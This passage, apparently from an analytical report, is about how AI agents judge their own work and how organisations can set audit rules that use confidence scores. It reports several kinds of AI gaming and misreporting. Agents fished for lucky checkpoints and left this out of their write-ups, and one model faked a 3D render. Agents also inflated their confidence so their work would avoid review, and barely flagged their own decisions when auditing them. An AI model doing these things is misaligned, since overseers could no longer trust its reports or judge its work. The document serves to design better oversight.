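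In tests by Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. Their confidence was most informative early in the run, when it rose faster on tasks they went on to solve. Later, their confidence on the other tasks caught up, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. Several of these models recovered much of the loss when they reflected on their work after submitting it.

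*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a report that early uncertainty predicts the outcome only when the run is nearly over. Because the results differ between studies, an operator who wants to stop runs early would need to test the rule on her own agent and kind of task.

### Looking for faults and asking another model

The reviewers in the table were fresh copies that had not done the work, so using a fresh copy was not enough to produce a useful warning. However, Kaddour and colleagues did not compare these reviewers' judgments with the agents' own statements about the same patches.

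Telling the copy to look for faults helped more. The share of failed patches rated at least 70% dropped from 72% to 45%. In one case, an agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier for each book, and its patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change that added the identifier to a list, and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for faults followed the data further, found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25%.

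But lower confidence is not necessarily a better warning. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on those that failed, so it didn't help a checker tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues improved GPT's calibration much more simply by adjusting the original ratings to fit the known success rate. This reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the fault-finding review. However, the adjustment keeps the ratings in the same order, so the AUROC remains at 0.58.

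For the other models, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude, though neither difference was statistically significant. A larger drop on failures helps a checker find them, and it raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. The fault-finding review cost 52 cents per patch and the ordinary one 23 cents, both far less than an hour of an engineer's time.

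Taking the lower of the predictions made before and after the work reduced overconfidence, but the AUROC was only 0.57 for GPT and 0.54 for Claude. Taking the higher one increased overconfidence to 44 points for GPT and 46 for Claude, but gave each model its best AUROC, 0.68 and 0.65 respectively. Less overconfident predictions are therefore not always better at separating correct work from incorrect work, though this particular result may be luck, given 100 tasks and several combinations to choose from.

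A different model might notice what the original one missed. In a small test with 25 patches, GPT put the average chance that a patch was correct at 74% for its own work and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini put it at 72% for its own work and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and part of each gap was justified, since GPT solved 35% of the full set of tasks and Gemini solved 22%.

Neither model was good at judging the other's patches. The AUROC was 0.39 when GPT reviewed Gemini's patches and 0.55 when Gemini reviewed GPT's, compared with 0.55 and 0.57 when they reviewed their own. With so few patches, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.25 or more, so an outside reviewer could still have a real advantage.

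Agreement among models is also a weak safeguard. Before the work began, GPT, Gemini and Claude all predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models reviewed the work for faults, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Much of that gain in accuracy would come from predicting failure more often, since that prediction is usually right when most patches fail.

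A reviewer also has to be able to inspect the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D render that GPT-5.5 faked. Catching the fake requires opening the 3D project and looking at the geometry, which a model that can't reliably operate the software won't do. Using a different model would not help if it had the same limitation. The Center also cites OpenAI's results from GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, in which an automated grader that could see everything it needed came fairly close to the human experts. It agreed with them about 5 points less often than they agreed with each other.

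### What happened on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning experiments, analysing data and designing charts. In an October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that graders would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that a score of 65% still means failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

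An AI agent can misjudge evidence that it produced. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the report would have seen a clear result backed by data. To find the mistake, a checker would have had to look at the settings or ask why so many answers were missing.

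In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. The tasks lean towards work that models still get wrong, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt.

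The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is more worrying for self-review than the low scores. If an editor corrected an agent's report and then let the agent choose which version to publish, the agent would tend to restore its own, mistakes included. A company can avoid this by letting the agent raise objections but having someone else choose.

A model that prefers its own work may still be able to rank pieces of that work by quality. Epoch's result can't show whether the models can rank their acceptable work above their unacceptable work, because none of it was acceptable. Any self-review that passed one of these pieces as ready would have been wrong.

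Greater capability may not remove a model's preference for its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes research by Jinming Yang and colleagues on 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse. A model will probably grade its report by the same standards it used to write it, and so will a fresh copy of that model.

### Honest mistakes and reports shaped by reward

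An agent's report on its work can be wrong because the agent misjudged the work, or because training or instructions rewarded it for appearing to succeed. In the second case, a confident report may not reflect what the agent found out, and better self-knowledge would not make the report more reliable.

Barkan and colleagues found some evidence of honest misjudgement. In one experiment, they offered models a series of contracts for programming tasks that paid $1 for each success and charged $1 for each failure. The models accepted or declined contracts in line with the chances of success they had stated, but many of these decisions were poor because the stated chances were too high. If the models had misreported their estimates, their decisions would probably have fitted different ones.

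Another Epoch experiment is harder to interpret. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had published but neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's achieved none. Both models' write-ups nevertheless implied success.

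Both agents had repeated nearly identical runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. The best of ten such runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. Fable wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only briefly in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also presented known techniques as if they were largely new. Few of the individual statements in the reports were false, so a checker who verified them one by one might have found little to correct.

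Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call this deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the notes show that the agents had recognised the problem. In the pilot experiment with the missing answers, by contrast, nothing in the published account suggests that GPT-6 Astra had noticed its mistake. Comparing an agent's notes with its report is one way to tell an honest error from a convenient omission, at least when the notes are a fair record of the work.

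Honest misjudgment and reports shaped by reward call for different remedies. If an agent honestly misjudges its work, its doubts may still be weakly informative, and a fault-finding review or an adjustment based on past results can help. If reward has shaped the report, the agent's confidence could be highest where it has most to gain from a favourable verdict. The checker then needs evidence that doesn't depend on the report, such as the full record of what the agent ran or a result that someone else has reproduced. Developers can also stop rewarding unverified claims of success.

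### How far agents resemble doctors

The reviewers who grew more confident after seeing a tidy patch resemble people who feel sure because the information in front of them makes a good story. In the library catalogue case, the ordinary reviewer judged the line the agent had written, which was fine, but didn't notice that another change was missing. Similarly, doctors in the autopsy studies were better at judging a diagnosis they had named than at suspecting a disease they had not thought of.

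Agents also get little feedback. A run normally ends when the agent hands over the work, and unless someone supplies information about whether the work succeeded, the next run starts without that information. The contract experiment tested the effect of providing this feedback. Each model received nine contracts one at a time, chosen so that it could complete half of them. Each time it accepted one, it learned whether it had succeeded. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures, but some became more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, and its profits rose.

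Its AUROC did not improve. It earned more because it took fewer contracts. Similarly, feedback made the trainee general practitioners more cautious but did not make their confidence a better guide to their errors. Caution can help only so much when the ranking is weak. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal spread and have an AUROC of 0.65, a model that accepts the better half of the contracts earns about 11 cents per contract offered, compared with 50 cents for a model with perfect ratings.

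Doctors and AI agents have not predicted their success on the same tasks, so we can't fairly compare how well they judge their own work. The closest evidence is a study of simpler questions by Trent Cash and colleagues, which Barkan and colleagues cite. Models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better, on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures.

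Unlike a hospital checking a doctor's diagnosis, an operator can have an agent repeat the same task ten times with no memory of the earlier runs. The software tasks described above took no more than about 15 minutes each. As with single answers, differences between the runs suggest where to look, but the runs can also agree because they all made the same mistake.

Many agent tasks can also be tested, whereas few patients have an autopsy. Suppose a test passes every correct patch and 30% of the faulty ones. By the formula in the first section, its AUROC is 0.85, far above anything Kaddour and colleagues got by asking for a prediction. If 35% of all patches are right, 64% of those that pass will be right. A test is most useful when someone other than the agent has written it, since an agent that misunderstood the request can repeat the mistake in its own test. This approach suits software better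 than most work. Nobody has a program that can decide whether a research plan is worth carrying out, for example, so Epoch's staff had to grade theirs by hand.

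## Setting a checking rule that uses confidence

When no automatic test can determine whether an output is right, someone has to check it by hand. People use these checks both to find errors to correct and to measure how common errors are. The number of checks is limited, so using more for one purpose leaves fewer for the other.

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 outputs a month from an expert or an AI system and can check 200. The expert or system is confident about 800, of which 5% are wrong (40 errors), and doubtful about the other 200, of which 30% are wrong (60 errors). At the start, the organisation knows how many outputs are in each group but not how many are wrong.

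### What counts as an error, and what it costs

An organisation has to define what counts as an error before it sets a checking rule. At Celje, the error rate among completely certain diagnoses was 40% under one definition and 9% under another, so an organisation that chooses its definition after seeing the results can make its experts look good or bad. The organisation should also record omissions separately from wrong answers, because experts' confidence is a much poorer guide to what they have overlooked.

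The next step is to estimate roughly what each kind of error costs, since that determines which outputs are worth checking. If a check costs $20, an uncaught error costs $1,000 and checkers catch every error, then any output with more than a 2% chance of being wrong is worth checking. Both groups in the example are above that cutoff, so the organisation should check all 1,000 outputs, and its limit of 200 loses more money than it saves. If an uncaught error costs only $300, the cutoff rises to 6.7% and the confident outputs aren't worth checking just to catch their errors. An organisation that has checked only doubtful outputs can't tell whether its confident ones are above or below the cutoff.

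### A random sample before anything else

The organisation should therefore spend its first month's checks on outputs drawn at random from all 1,000. It would find about 20 errors, about 12 in doubtful outputs and 8 in confident ones. That is 40 fewer than it would find by checking the doubtful group, but it would learn whether doubt is a useful guide to which outputs to check.

With those results, the AUROC is about 0.72, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.83. Confidence is clearly useful here, though the sample is too small to measure precisely how useful. A first sample of 50 would contain only about five errors, and its interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.94, so the organisation might be unable to rule out that confidence was useless. If a larger sample still gives an AUROC close to 0.5, the rule should not use confidence.

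The sample also helps to choose the groups. Two or three are usually enough, since each needs enough checks to give a meaningful error rate. Each expert or model needs its own groups and its own ranking.

### Moving some checks to the confident group

From the second month, the organisation could use all 200 checks on the doubtful outputs. It would find all 60 errors there but learn nothing about the 40 in the confident group. If it instead moves 50 checks to randomly chosen confident outputs, it finds about 45 errors in the 150 doubtful outputs it checks and two or three in the 50 confident ones, for a total of 47 or 48. It misses 12 or 13 more errors each month, but gets its first ongoing evidence about the 800 confident outputs.

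That evidence is thin at first. Suppose the 50 checks find no errors. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample of n checks at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 50 checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%, so the result is compatible with as many as 46 errors among the 800 outputs. In the example, where the true rate is 5%, the audit would find no errors in about one month in 14. If the audit finds two errors, the estimated rate is 4%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 14%, or from 4 errors to about 110.

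Results from several months can be pooled as long as nothing important has changed. After a year the organisation would have 600 checks of confident outputs and about 30 errors, enough to place the error rate between roughly 3.5% and 7%. Very low error rates take more checks to establish. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an analysis of the time that AI saves, gives an example in which a user would need 352 checked drafts without an error. This would rule out error rates above about 0.85%, but only for the kind of task the drafts came from.

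In 1980, Cameron, McGoogan and Watson, who ran the Edinburgh study of 1978, proposed a version of this rule, a "partial audit" of deaths. Clinicians would still request autopsies in the cases that interested them, and would also seek permission for autopsies in an additional agreed share of deaths, say 20%. The cases clinicians chose correspond to the doubtful group in the example, and the additional 20% corresponds to the audit of confident outputs.

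In their own units, where doctors' requests were no guide to errors, the extra autopsies would have barely reduced the number of errors found. The rule is weaker if doctors pick the 20%, because they may approach the relatives most likely to agree or avoid the cases most likely to embarrass them. Saracci recommends a random draw, which would avoid this, and allows different fractions for different classes of patient. He also asks hospitals to record the characteristics of every sampled patient who did not have an autopsy, and the reason. A hospital could use the doctors' certainty as one more way to divide patients into classes.

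### Measuring the error rate as precisely as possible

An organisation that mainly wants to know its overall error rate should divide its checks quite differently. The standard answer is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who set it out in 1934. If group h has N_h outputs, and S_h is the standard deviation of the results within it, the group's share of n checks is

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_g S_g

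where the sum runs over all the groups. When each output is either right or wrong, S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the group's error rate. For the confident group, N × S is 800 × 0.218, or 174. For the doubtful group it is 200 × 0.458, or 92. The confident group therefore gets 200 × 174/266, or 131 checks, and the doubtful group gets 69.

Most of the checks go to the confident group, even though its outputs are more reliable, because it is much larger. Misjudging its error rate by one percentage point changes the estimated total by eight errors, compared with two for the doubtful group. Each doubtful output is still about twice as likely to be checked as each confident one.

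The table compares five ways of using 200 checks. The margins give a 95% interval around the true overall rate of 10%. They are approximate, especially where few checks go to the confident group.

| Checks of doubtful outputs | Checks of confident outputs | Errors found, on average | Margin for the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 60 | No estimate |
| 150 | 50 | 47.5 | ±4.7 points |
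| 100 | 100 | 35 | ±3.4 points |
| 69 | 131 (Neyman) | 27 | ±3.2 points |
| About 40 | About 160 (random audit of everything) | 20 | ±3.7 points |

No row is best on both measures, but some are easy to reject. An even split beats a random audit of everything on both. Neyman allocation catches about eight fewer errors than an even split and narrows the margin by only 0.2 points, a trade few organisations would think worthwhile.

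Dividing checks equally among confidence groups can also give a poor estimate of accuracy when the groups differ greatly in size. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, of which about 81% were correct. With 200 checks divided equally, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points. It fell to 2.46 when each group's share of the checks matched its size, and to 2.41 under Neyman allocation. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than ignoring confidence, because it put too many checks into confidence levels that the model rarely used.

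Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to find. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that estimating them from a small first sample can make the final estimate far less precise than it should be. In the worked example, a first check of 20 confident outputs would find no errors 36% of the time. An auditor who put that result into the formula would set S to zero for the group and never check it again. The paper's method avoids this by drawing a plausible value of S at random before each check, so a group that has had few checks keeps getting more. A simpler precaution is to set a minimum number of checks for every group.

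Another version of the rule applies when checks take more time or money in some groups than in others. Each group's share of the checks is then proportional to N_h S_h divided by the square root of the time or money one check takes. If a doubtful output takes four times as long to check as a confident one, its group gets half the weight it would get if both took equally long.

### Weighting the results

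Once some outputs are more likely to be checked than others, the raw share of errors is misleading. Under the split of 150 and 50, suppose the checks find 45 errors in the doubtful group and 2 in the confident one. That is 47 errors in 200 checks, or 23.5%, more than twice the true overall rate. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each error by the chance that its output had of being checked. With N outputs, e = 1 for a wrong one and 0 for a right one, and π for the chance of a check,

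estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ e/π

where the sum covers only the outputs checked. A doubtful output had a chance of 150/200, so each error found there counts as 1.33 errors. A confident one had a chance of 50/800 and counts as 16. The weighted total is 60 + 32 = 92 errors, or 9.2% of the outputs. If the audit had found 3 confident errors, the estimate would have been 10.8%.

Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of being checked. If every check in a month went to low-confidence outputs, no formula can estimate the error rate of the high-confidence ones from that month's data.

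The US Internal Revenue Service has long used separate audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to find incorrect returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency makes the estimate by auditing a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, with different fractions for different kinds of taxpayer. The agency's other audits go to returns that look likely to be wrong. The random audits also supply the data for one of the main scoring systems that pick those returns, which improves the search for errors. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers. In the paper's tests on past returns, choosing only the most suspicious ones gave badly biased estimates of total unpaid tax, and a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

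### Sampling by uncertainty

Confidence scores often take many values, and sorting them into two or three groups throws away some of the information. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let each item have its own chance of being checked. A model first predicts the result for every item, and the checks then correct the predictions. If f is the prediction, Y the true result, π the chance of a check, and ξ is 1 if the check takes place and 0 if it doesn't, the estimated average is

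(1/N) Σ [f + (Y − f) × ξ/π]

For an audit, Y is 1 if an output is wrong and 0 if it is right, and f is its predicted chance of being wrong. An unchecked output adds f to the estimate. A checked output adds f plus a correction, Y − f, which is weighted up to represent similar unchecked outputs. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the corrections remove their bias.

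Good predictions make the estimate more precise. The best probability of checking an output is proportional to the typical size of the model's mistake, √E[(Y − f)²]. If f is 5% for every confident output and 30% for every doubtful one, this equals √(f(1 − f)), and the method divides the checks as Neyman allocation does. In one experiment by Zrnic and Candès, it needed over 80% fewer labels than a method that used no predictions. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) adapted the idea to testing language models and matched the precision of random sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions.

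Overconfidence can eliminate this advantage. An output with a 1% chance of being checked gets a weight of 100, so finding a single error in such an output would add almost 10 percentage points to the estimated error rate of 1,000 outputs. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found that sampling by a poorly trained model's uncertainty could give less precise results than random sampling. GPT-4o's stated confidence caused similar problems in their text-labelling tests because it was often too high.

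The remedy in both papers is to mix in some random sampling. If an organisation checks 20% of its outputs and picks half of those checks at random from all the outputs, every output has at least a 10% chance of being checked, and no single error can add more than about one point to the estimate. Li and colleagues use early results to choose how much random sampling to mix in, so an organisation with unreliable confidence scores ends up with something close to a random audit.

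### Other reasons to check

Ranking outputs by confidence alone can work poorly when some errors do more harm than others. In the example, a doubtful output is six times as likely to be wrong as a confident one. Confident outputs should still be checked first if an error in them would do more than six times as much harm as an error in a doubtful one. A hospital might check every confident decision to stop a cancer patient's treatment before it looks at a doubtful diagnosis of a mild rash.

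Some reviewers also consider how easily they could correct an error. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by the chance of an error, multiplied by how correctable it is and how much harm it does, and divided by the cost of review. They tested this score on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong. With 144 checks, ranking by the score caught almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking by risk alone. However, the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the wrong answers caught using the score, compared with about 43 of those caught using risk alone. This result depends on weights the researchers chose. Their ranking also left more harm unreviewed when they counted errors by severity, because some of the worst errors were hard to correct. If a reviewer can withhold a wrong answer, finding it can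 be worthwhile even when it is hard to correct.

The type of case can matter as much as confidence. In Britton's Swedish study, confident diagnoses were much less reliable in patients over 70. A hospital that finds the same pattern should check confident diagnoses much more often in older patients, which it could do by splitting the confident group by age. But each split leaves fewer checks per group, so it makes sense only when the audit has found enough errors to show that the groups really differ.

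A second, independent answer can expose confident errors if it doesn't repeat them. Suppose another expert answers all 1,000 questions and also gets 100 wrong. If she repeats half of the first expert's 100 mistakes and gets the other half right, the two disagree on 100 questions: 50 that only he got wrong and 50 that only she did. Checking those 100 finds 50 of his errors, a yield of 50% compared with 30% in the doubtful group. If she repeats 90 of his mistakes instead, the two disagree on only 20 questions, and checking them finds 10 of his errors but misses the 90 she repeated.

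With AI, the second answer has to come from a source other than the agent that did the work. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated decisions about scarce resources. Agents auditing their own work flagged well under 1% of their decisions, while a separate auditing agent flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy it was enforcing. A flag doesn't prove there was an error, but an auditor that flags almost nothing can't help anyone decide which decisions to check. When the separate auditor had more cases than it could handle, it judged the ones it reached about as well as before but left many unexamined. An organisation that uses a separate auditor should count the cases it skips.

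A model that judges answers well does not necessarily reduce the number of human checks needed to measure the error rate. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs. People would still have to mark a sample of answers to find out how often each judge was wrong. Only 6 pairs would have needed fewer human checks than a random audit, and none would have on a second set of questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as a random audit. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 81%, because GPT-5.5 was usually right.

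A model's internal activity may be a better guide to its confident errors than its outputs are. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing answers to financial questions for human review. When reviewers could check a fifth of the answers, methods that used only the model's outputs caught 7–25% of the confident wrong answers, which is about as many as a random audit would catch, or fewer. Probes of the model's internal activity caught 26–40%.

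Automatic tests are the most useful of these where they exist, because they can cover every output. The test imagined in the previous section, which passes every right output and 30% of the wrong ones, would flag 70 errors among the 1,000 outputs, including 28 of the 40 confident ones. If people then review the 70 flagged outputs and use the remaining 130 checks on doubtful outputs that passed, they find about 15 more errors, for a total of 85, compared with 60 from checking doubtful outputs alone. The organisation would still need to audit some confident outputs that passed, since nothing else would reveal what the test can't detect.

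### Confidence that rises to avoid a check

A rule based on confidence gives experts a reason to change the confidence they report. A doctor who finds reviews slow or embarrassing may start to write "certain" where she used to write "probable". If a company trains an AI system with a reward for every output that needs no human review, the system could learn to state higher confidence without becoming more accurate. This can happen without anyone intending it. Liu and Wu found that physicians' overconfidence changed after the physicians read a few sentences about who was responsible.

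Suppose half of the doubtful outputs in the example become "confident" in this way. The confident group now has 900 outputs and 70 errors, so its error rate rises from 5% to 7.8%. An audit of 50 outputs a month would usually need about 11 months to detect this rise. But the share of outputs the expert calls confident jumps from 80% to 90%, which anyone who keeps count will notice at once. The jump alone could mean the expert has improved or the cases have become easier. If the overall error rate stays at 10%, that would point to inflation, so the organisation should respond to a jump by temporarily auditing more of the confident outputs to measure that rate.

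Penalties for individual experts are a weak deterrent. If an expert reports being confident in an output that has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that the audit selects it and finds an error is 0.3 × 1/16, or less than 2%. A heavy penalty could also push experts to call everything doubtful, which would make their ratings useless.

Another defence is to let the audit's findings move the cutoff. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, check every output whose confidence is below a threshold and each of the others with a small probability γ. They aim to let no more than a chosen share α of all errors escape. After each error they find, they change the threshold by

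η × (1 − π − α) / π

where π is the chance that the output had of being checked and η sets the size of the steps. If α is 20%, γ is 5% and η is 0.01, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.15, and an error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.002. The large step makes up for the 19 in 20 errors above the threshold that the spot checks miss.

If confidence becomes inflated, more errors turn up in the spot checks, so the threshold rises and more outputs get a full check. This extra checking keeps the share of errors that escape near its target, α. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. Their proof doesn't assume that confidence is calibrated, or even informative, and it allows confidence to change in response to earlier audits. With the settings above, the bound is 12 percentage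 points after 1,000 errors and 1.2 after 10,000, so the guarantee suits an AI system with a huge output better than a hospital department.

The method limits escaped errors, so it can't also guarantee that checking stays within a fixed budget. To let only 20% of errors escape in the worked example, the organisation would have to check 600 outputs: all 200 doubtful ones and half of the confident ones. A random audit with the same target would have to check 800.

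### Drift

The error rate can also change when nobody has a reason to inflate their confidence, for example because a hospital takes on different patients, a company replaces one AI model with another, or users start giving an old model harder tasks. If the error rate among confident outputs doubled from 5% to 10%, an audit of 50 of them a month would typically need nearly four months to detect it. When the organisation knows about a change, such as a new model version or a new kind of task, it should take another random sample of everything without waiting for the audit, because neither the old error rates nor the old AUROC can be assumed to hold.

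The doubtful group may give an earlier warning of unannounced changes, since the organisation checks most of it and finds many errors there every month. But confident errors can become more common while the doubtful group stays the same, for example when a new disease closely resembles a familiar one.

### Checkers who defer

All of these calculations assume that the checker is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, asked ten physicians in Japan to read 20 patient histories, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, and to say whether the list contained the right one. Half of the lists did. The physicians accepted the list in 87 of 100 judgments when it contained the right diagnosis, and in 64 of 100 when it did not. The study was small and allowed only three minutes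 per case, though many real checkers would have about the same amount of time.

A checker who catches only 36% of errors and raises no false alarms would report a clean sample of 50 confident outputs in about 40% of months, even with a true error rate of 5%. The audit would then reassure the organisation mainly because the checker had agreed with the expert. To detect this, the organisation can slip some outputs with known errors into the checker's pile and count how many she catches. It can also include outputs known to be right and count the false alarms. If she flags a share q of the real outputs, catches a share d of the known errors and wrongly flags a share a of the right outputs, the true error rate is about

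(q − a) / (d − a)

For the physicians in Japan, d was 0.36 and a was 0.13. If they flagged 14% of a set of outputs, the formula would give a true error rate of about 4%. If they flagged 15%, it would give about 9%. With checkers this unreliable, better training or more time per case would improve the audit more than a larger sample would.

Checkers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI coding agents on tasks with a hidden defect and then rated how sure they were that the solution met all the requirements. They gave 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 rated tasks where they had failed to deal with the defect. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw how their first solutions performed. Those who resolved the defects had spent substantially longer on the task, so an organisation may learn more from how long each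 check took than from how sure the checker was.

Checkers may defer less to the expert if, for at least part of the audit, they work from the original evidence and write down their own answer before they see the expert's answer or its confidence rating. Each check then takes longer, so the same budget covers fewer outputs.
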